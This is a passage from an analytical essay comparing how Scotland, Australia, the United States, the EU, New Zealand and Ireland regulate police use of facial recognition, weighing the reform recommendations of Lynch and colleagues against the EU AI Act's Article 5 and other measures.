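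The 2020 Act requires the affirmative procedure for a revised code, as Gray pointed out, so the Scottish Parliament has to approve the regulations that bring it into effect. Plastow had told the committee that the "negative procedure" would apply, without a full vote. Members still could not amend the code line by line as they could a bill, so his argument for a new Act holds. But a code with a chapter on watchlists, locations and authorisation would have more democratic backing than he suggested, and the 2020 Act already allows him to write one.

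William Webster, the Scottish commissioner's counterpart for England and Wales, is less impressed by the code, calling it "a poor substitute for primary legislation" in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026). He says that nothing stops Police Scotland from buying and using facial recognition equipment, and he expects Scotland to fall behind England and Wales once Westminster legislates.

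Scotland's example supports Lynch and Campbell's call for both a statute and a regulator, because a regulator without a statute on live use cannot decide whether that use should begin. But Scotland cannot be a model for the whole scheme. The 2024 chapter also recommends explicit statutory authorisation and independent approval of police operations, and Scottish law requires neither for live facial recognition.

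### Australia: systems first, law later

In 2017 the Australian Prime Minister and the leaders of all the states and territories signed an agreement to share face images for policing, national security and other purposes. A central hub would connect agencies for verification and identification, and a national system would hold driver licence pictures. The agreement barred agencies from relying on a match as the only proof of identity, and kept private companies out of one-to-many searches. However, Lynch and colleagues thought its list of permitted purposes reflected a broad view of safety and security.

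The Australian government introduced a bill in 2018 to authorise the Department of Home Affairs to run the system. Critics objected to its vague definitions, weak oversight and powers for non-state bodies. The bill lapsed before the 2019 election, and the government reintroduced it. In October 2019 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security sent it back for redrafting. The committee wanted privacy safeguards, parliamentary oversight, annual reports on use, and a detailed agreement binding every participant. No amendments had appeared when Lynch and colleagues published a year later.

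They treat this as a cautionary tale, which is fair as far as timing goes. But the committee also did what Lynch hopes a legislature will do when it read a proposal for mass face-matching and refused to pass it as drafted. Nobody could have done that with an internal police policy.

Parliament eventually passed the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. The Act limits the national services largely to one-to-one verification and allows one-to-many searches only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. The 2024 chapter, published a few months later, still found "no discrete law" on facial recognition in Australia. That was out of date for identity matching but remained true of live cameras and of searches police run on their own systems.

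It is harder to establish how much Australian police use live facial recognition. Lynch and colleagues called the evidence "patchy" in 2020. Lynch and Campbell later wrote that forces across Australia use the technology, but cited only a 2016 media release from the Northern Territory and a web page from New South Wales.

### Clearview AI and the code that nobody joined

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Clearview AI offered free trials of its facial recognition software to the Australian Federal Police and to police in Victoria, Queensland and South Australia. Police at first denied using it. Lynch and colleagues concluded that Australian forces, like New Zealand police and the force in Bridges, need no specific authority to use facial recognition so long as no law forbids it.

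The federal Information Commissioner investigated Clearview jointly with her British counterpart and ruled against it in late 2021. She found that the company had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. It had also failed to notify people, to check the accuracy of what it disclosed, and to set up proper compliance practices. She ordered it to destroy the images it had collected of Australians. In a separate decision, she found that the Federal Police had breached their privacy obligations and told them to improve their procedures and training.

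General privacy law eventually worked against both the supplier and a police force, which complicates the claim that facial recognition needs its own statute. But the trials were over by the time the Commissioner ruled, and the federal Privacy Act does not generally cover state police, which made up three of the four forces involved.

Australia had also tried a voluntary code. The Biometrics Institute, an industry body, obtained official approval for a privacy code in 2006, but the Privacy Commissioner revoked it in 2012 because too few organisations had subscribed. That failure is good evidence for Recommendation 7, which proposes a code of practice for biometric information under New Zealand's Privacy Act, because codes under that Act bind the organisations they cover whether or not they sign up. New Zealand has since adopted a biometrics code under the Act.

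### Two proposals for Australian reform

Lynch and Campbell drew on two Australian proposals for specific legislation. In 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended that the federal, state and territory governments all pass laws that expressly protect human rights. The laws would cover use in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and high-risk uses such as policing. The Commission wanted a moratorium on both until the laws were in place.

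The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney produced a model law in 2022. It ties legal duties to the level of risk, sets technical standards and privacy requirements, and gives oversight to a properly funded regulator with expertise in human rights. The institute suggested the Information Commissioner or the Human Rights Commission for this role. The two proposals aren't fully independent of each other, because Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, worked on both.

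The chapter illustrates the risk of delay with the example of ClubsNSW, which represents registered clubs in New South Wales. After the state government dropped a reform bill, ClubsNSW announced plans to extend facial recognition to all the state's pubs and clubs.

Later cases about shops support the same conclusion. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had breached privacy law by scanning its customers' faces, and in 2025 made a similar finding against the department store Kmart. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the main finding against Bunnings. It accepted that Bunnings could scan customers without consent to combat serious retail crime, but agreed with the Commissioner that the company had not informed them properly. The regulator and the tribunal thus disagreed about whether the same general Act required consent for the same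 cameras. Australia still had no statute like the institute's model law to settle that question.

### Would a Scottish commissioner have helped?

A commissioner like Scotland's would have helped against the police denials. Plastow can demand information from Police Scotland and take a refusal to court, which gives the chief constable a reason to find out what detectives have been testing. But the commissioner would first have to suspect something.

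The Scottish office would have achieved little against Clearview itself. The Commissioner can review what others do on behalf of the police, but cannot demand information from a supplier or order it to delete pictures. In Australia, a general privacy regulator used such powers against Clearview.

The Scottish remit also does not suit a network like Australia's, which joined police forces to licensing authorities and a federal department. In 2018, the politician Liam McArthur argued in Biometric Update that the new commissioner should be able to refer cases to the courts and should cover biometrics in education, health and retail. The Act allowed court referrals but limited the remit to policing. The remit does not even cover all police. The British Transport Police could use live facial recognition at a Scottish station without Plastow's oversight, as he complained in *Scotland's biometrics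 commissioner renews call for legislation* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

Scottish ministers can add bodies to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's remit by regulation and have agreed to consider adding prisons, according to O'Sullivan's *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* (2026). In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner review of functions consultation response*, Webster supports a wider remit but warns that the office already has limited capacity. He also asks whether a duty to "promote" biometrics might compromise its independence. This is a slightly harsh reading of the Act, since the duty is to promote lawful and ethical *practices*.

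The biometrics commissioner that Lynch and colleagues designed for New Zealand would deal with the Australian failures better than the Scottish original. It would cover every state agency, and placing it in the Privacy Commissioner's office would put it alongside a regulator that can act against private companies. New Zealand has one national police force and no states, so it would avoid the gap that left most Australian police forces outside the federal ruling. New Zealand Police did not fully comply with the Privacy Commissioner's deletion order, which suggests that enforcement would be harder to fix by redesigning the office.

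## City bans in the United States and the European Union's limits on live identification

Several American cities have banned their own police from using facial recognition, and the European Union bans most live use by police in public places. These bans go further than anything in Scotland or Australia. Lynch and her co-authors did not recommend a general ban for New Zealand. Lynch has been more favourable to the European approach, although she worries that its exceptions for police could make live facial recognition look acceptable.

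### What the American measures forbid

In 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. The ban also covers information from anyone else's system, so officers cannot get around it by sending a photograph to a neighbouring force. It does not cover private companies or federal agencies. Oakland and Berkeley followed with similar bans. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by also banning private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking one's own phone.

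Most of the state laws Lynch and colleagues listed were narrower. Oregon and New Hampshire barred face searches of police body camera footage, and Maine and Vermont restricted them on police drone footage. Michigan required police to destroy facial recognition data from people who were arrested but never charged, or who were acquitted.

Lynch and colleagues also wrote in November 2020 that Massachusetts alone had "passed a law" placing comprehensive limits on police use of facial recognition, but it had not yet done so. Their footnote refers to a state senate bill, which they correctly describe later in the same passage as one the senate had passed to pause police use while a commission studied it. The police reform act that the governor signed on 31 December 2020 contained no pause. Police in Massachusetts need a court order for a face search, except in an emergency or to identify a dead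 person. The court need only find reasonable grounds to think the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation. Lynch and Chen repeated the claim in 2021, when it was true, but still relied on the senate bill.

Vermont would have been a better example for Lynch and colleagues. In October 2020 it barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorised it, apart from some drone use. This is close to the moratorium they wanted for New Zealand, yet they mention only Vermont's rule on drones.

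Maine passed a broader law in 2021, which Lynch and Chen call the strongest in the country. It bars most government use, including in schools. Police may request a facial recognition search only if they have probable cause, the standard for an American search warrant. They cannot arrest or search anyone based on a match alone, and local forces cannot own the software.

The United States still has no general federal statute on the use of facial recognition by state and local police, according to briefing material in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026). Local bans therefore matter. Those in Oakland, Berkeley and Portland were still in place in 2025, but San Francisco voters weakened their city's wider surveillance ordinance in March 2024 by letting police use new tools for up to a year before seeking approval from the city's elected supervisors.

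New Orleans, not one of Lynch's examples, banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. Its officers then received live alerts from a private camera network until the police chief paused the alerts in 2025. A ban that covers only public agencies is easy to get around if a private group can run the cameras, which is a good argument for Portland's approach.

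### The case for a ban, and Lynch's reply

Lynch and colleagues described a ban or moratorium as a "possible, if unlikely" approach, but went on to recommend a moratorium on live use by police. They evidently meant that a ban on the technology as a whole was unlikely. A year later, Lynch and Chen gave the main reason against a blanket ban, which is that it would probably cover low-risk systems.

San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition ban within months because the original wording created problems for staff whose phones unlocked with a face scan. But the amendment shows that lawmakers can fix an overbroad ban by adding an exception.

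The best case for a ban applies to live identification in public places, not to phones. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor made this case in June 2021. Their joint statement, which Lynch and Chen quote at length, argued that remote identification in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". A warrant would not solve this problem, because even if a judge decides that police have good reason to look for one suspect, the camera still has to scan everyone else who walks past. In October 2021, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces.

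The point about low-risk systems does not apply to this narrower ban, which would not cover airport gates or searches of stored footage. Lynch and Chen also put some uses in an "unacceptable" category, including systems that could track people or recognise them from a distance. They therefore disagree with the European regulators only about whether the law should allow exceptions for emergencies and serious crime, and whether those exceptions would stay narrow. Lynch and colleagues wanted a moratorium with conditions for lifting it, which assumes that live use can be acceptable.

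New York's experience gives some support for starting with a moratorium. In July 2020 its legislature voted to pause facial recognition in schools for two years and ordered a study of the effects on privacy. In 2023, after the study, the state's education department banned the technology from schools. The pause gave officials time to collect evidence before deciding whether to allow or ban it.

### Garvie's proposals and the New Zealand recommendations

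Lynch and her co-authors found more to use in *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University. Instead of banning facial recognition, its authors proposed different conditions for different searches:

- Police would need individual suspicion of criminal conduct before any face search.
- They would need a court order, based on probable cause, to search driver licence and identity card photographs, and could do so only for serious offences.
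- They could use live facial recognition only in a life-threatening public emergency, again with a court order based on probable cause.
- They would have to remove people whom a court had acquitted, or whose charges prosecutors had dropped, from the mugshots they search.

The paper also recommended public reporting, audits, tests for racial bias and a ban on tracking people by race, religion or politics. It said police should suspend searches of licence photographs until legislatures had regulated them.

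Lynch and colleagues adopted much of this in a looser form. Their Recommendation 8 would deny New Zealand Police the power to run "general speculative searches" across the passport or driver licence databases, which hold pictures of most adults, the great majority of whom have never been suspects. It would allow access only in very clear situations involving a specific risk to public safety. That is probably a stricter test for when police may search than Garvie's "serious offences", but the recommendation does not specify who decides, whereas Garvie would leave the decision to a judge.

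To show why a limit was needed, Lynch and colleagues pointed to an existing scheme that lets Police check identities against other agencies' records. Police had sent Immigration New Zealand more than 250,000 queries in under a year, while Customs had consulted the prison service's records 362 times. The comparison is limited because Customs was responding to alerts about particular people at the border. Lynch and colleagues also acknowledge that not every police query involved a photograph. The figures show how quickly access to another agency's records can become routine, but not that officers were running face searches. The Privacy Commissioner had no statutory oversight of these exchanges.

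Recommendation 12 is that Police consider a threshold of "reasonable suspicion" or similar before comparing a face with the images they already hold. This matches Garvie's first condition. It would stop an officer from searching for someone out of curiosity, or identifying everyone at a protest, but it protects only the person in the uploaded picture. The software still compares that picture with everyone in the database, most of whom are not suspected of the crime. When Lynch and colleagues wrote, the police system held about two million images, including some 250,000 of firearms licence holders. A suspicion threshold therefore needs to be paired with a rule about whose pictures police may search, which is why Recommendation 8 is important ("Information sharing agreements for facial images must be appropriate and transparent").

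### European data protection law

European law restricted facial recognition before anyone drafted rules for artificial intelligence. The General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data as a special category when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. This category covers the template that software makes from a photograph, but not an ordinary photograph itself. That distinction avoids the main difficulty with the broad Scottish definition that Lynch and colleagues offered New Zealand.

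A separate directive on police investigations lets police process biometric data to identify a person only where this is "strictly necessary" and subject to safeguards, and normally only if a law authorises it. To show strict necessity, police have to establish that a less intrusive method would not work, not just that face searches are quicker.

Simmler and Canova, in *Facial recognition technology in law enforcement*, argue that a general power to collect evidence cannot justify a face search. Police first collect an image, then turn it into a template and compare it, then act on the result. Each step interferes with people's rights in its own way, and the second creates a kind of data that the photograph did not contain. A law that allows police to take a picture therefore does not settle whether they may run it through facial recognition software. New Zealand's new recording powers leave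 the same question unresolved.

In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian authorities had violated a protester's rights when police used facial recognition on CCTV footage and social media images to identify him.

### From a moratorium to Article 5

In January 2020, a leaked draft of a European Commission policy paper included the option of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years. Lynch and colleagues wrote that the EU had "signalled it would pass" this ban. That is too strong, because the ban was only an option in a leaked draft, and the Commission dropped it within weeks. The published paper required only that remote biometric identification, the EU's term for identifying people at a distance, be justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards.

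The Commission then proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021. The draft prohibited live identification by police in public places, with exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have banned live use outright, as Biometric Update's *US state, Ireland curb police use of facial recognition* reported. Negotiations with the member states' governments restored the exceptions, which remain in Article 5 of the final Act. The table compares the draft and the Act with Recommendation 15, in which Lynch and colleagues set conditions for any state use of facial recognition in public places.

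| | 2021 draft | Article 5 of the final Act | Recommendation 15 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Finding victims of crime and missing children; preventing terrorism or an imminent threat to life; pursuing suspects | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing terrorism or an imminent threat to life; locating or identifying suspects | Serious crime or significant risks to public safety |
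| Offences | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | "Serious crime", with no definition |
| Approval | A judge or independent authority, in advance | A judge or independent authority with binding powers, in advance | Independent oversight or authorisation |
| Urgent cases | Police may start first and apply during or after use | Police may start first but must apply within 24 hours; if refused, they must stop and delete the data | No rule |
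| Place | Limits on time and area | Limits on time and area | Specific locations |

The EU's final text is stricter than the draft on almost every point. The shorter list of offences matters more than the rise in the sentence threshold from three years to four, because the draft's list included fraud and other crimes that pose no physical danger. Lynch and Chen's summary of the draft gives only the three-year threshold, which makes the exception look wider than it was.

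Recommendation 15, which Lynch and colleagues published five months before the draft, has the same basic design. Its most distinctive condition is reasonable suspicion. The nearest European equivalent allows police to use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. That would rule out watchlists like those in Cardiff, unless each person on them met the test.

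New Zealand could most usefully copy the European Union's rule on urgent cases. When a New Zealand police Superintendent approves live facial recognition in an emergency, nobody outside the police has to review the decision. Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the police would have a day to seek approval from a judge or an independent authority.

Police can use live facial recognition under Article 5's exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it. That law may be stricter than Article 5. A state can also decline to allow any live use, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urges campaigners to demand this in its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. Simmler and Canova consider it a shortcoming that the Act contains detailed rules on biometric systems but not the legal basis that police need. A New Zealand statute would have to provide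 both.

### Searches after the event

The Act is much more permissive about retrospective facial recognition. Article 26(10) requires police using it to search for a suspect or a convicted person to get approval in advance or within 48 hours. But they need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Identifying an unknown face on CCTV is one of the main reasons police run these searches, so the exception may cover much of their everyday use. Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that this part of the text was looser than the deal negotiators had reached in December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

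Recommendation 12 is stronger in that its suspicion threshold would apply to every comparison, but it is weaker because officers would judge for themselves whether they had met that threshold.

The prohibitions, including the one on live identification, have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 26(10) is one of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, to as late as December 2027 for biometric systems.

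### Will other countries follow?

When Police published the 2021 review, Lynch said that New Zealand "must keep up" with European moves to restrict high-risk uses (Victoria University of Wellington, *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology*, 2021). Lynch's *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing and Security* (2024) uses three case studies to examine why the technology is hard to regulate. It starts from the premise that scholars and campaigners had written a good deal about the technology's effects on rights and security, but less about what principled regulation should look like.

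A month later, in *Reining in AI*, a commentary for the New Zealand news site Newsroom, Lynch called the Act "a firm foundation for people-centred regulation". She wrote that New Zealand, by comparison, lacked strong privacy law, accessible ways to complain, real penalties and an up-to-date law on state surveillance. She expected the Act to influence norms worldwide because the EU is such a large market. She also noted that the Act does not cover national security, defence or the military, and that by defining when live identification is justified, the EU "may be seen to be endorsing the technology".

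That warning is the best part of the piece, and it brings her close to the campaigners who wanted a full ban. A law that sets out when police may scan a crowd permits them to do it in some cases, and forces that had never considered it might then buy the cameras. But having no statute on the subject did not stop police in England and Wales from using them.

The prediction about worldwide influence fits the Act's product standards better than its rule on live identification. Companies that want European customers must meet those standards, and may find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet to build databases, which is Clearview AI's business model. But the rule on live identification restricts what police do with a system, so a supplier can sell the same cameras to a force in London or Auckland without breaking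 Article 5.

Earlier experience with suppliers was also mixed. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during protests over racial injustice and ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Lynch and Chen noted that these were not the main suppliers, that Clearview AI, NEC and others kept selling it, and that police in New South Wales still used Microsoft's product. They reported that Facebook shut down its facial recognition system in 2021 and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion users. Facebook did so partly because it had settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data. So a local law can change what a global company does, at least when it lets people sue for damages.

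There is less sign that the Act has influenced police law elsewhere. Britain has expanded police use of live facial recognition since the EU passed it, and planned British legislation would support wider use. New Zealand's 2026 recording powers contain no rule on face comparison.

### Ireland's 2026 Act

Lynch now works in Ireland, which has passed a law on police facial recognition. A 2023 Act already allowed the Irish police, the Garda Síochána, to use body cameras, drones and live feeds from other people's CCTV. In December 2023 the government published an outline of further powers, limited to retrospective facial recognition. A parliamentary committee examined the outline and made 32 recommendations in February 2024, according to a briefing by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2025). The government introduced the full bill in December 2025, and parliament passed it in July 2026 as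 the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act.

The government's AI Advisory Council had warned that police facial recognition would be a "watershed" for Irish policing. It said that any statute must set out the legal basis, the permitted uses and how police compile their databases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FRT use in policing 'high-risk'*. The Council also wanted independent tests in real conditions, because existing accuracy results came from well-lit, cooperative settings such as border control. Lynch has recommended the same order for New Zealand, with public debate and expert advice before a statute.

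The result still disappointed many who had asked for a proper law. In June a legal expert and civil rights campaigners said the bill "lacks legal clarity" and could conflict with the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. The justice department then added substantial amendments in the last days of the parliamentary term, more than two years after the committee reported. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a sharply critical newsletter article, argues that the Act could undermine protections for people across the EU, not just in Ireland.

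Ireland, unlike most EU members, can stay out of EU measures on policing and criminal justice. The AI Act's preamble applies this exemption to Article 5's rules on live identification and to Article 26(10), to the extent that Ireland has not joined the underlying EU schemes for police and judicial cooperation. In those areas, the Irish parliament has to write the limits itself, much as New Zealand's would.
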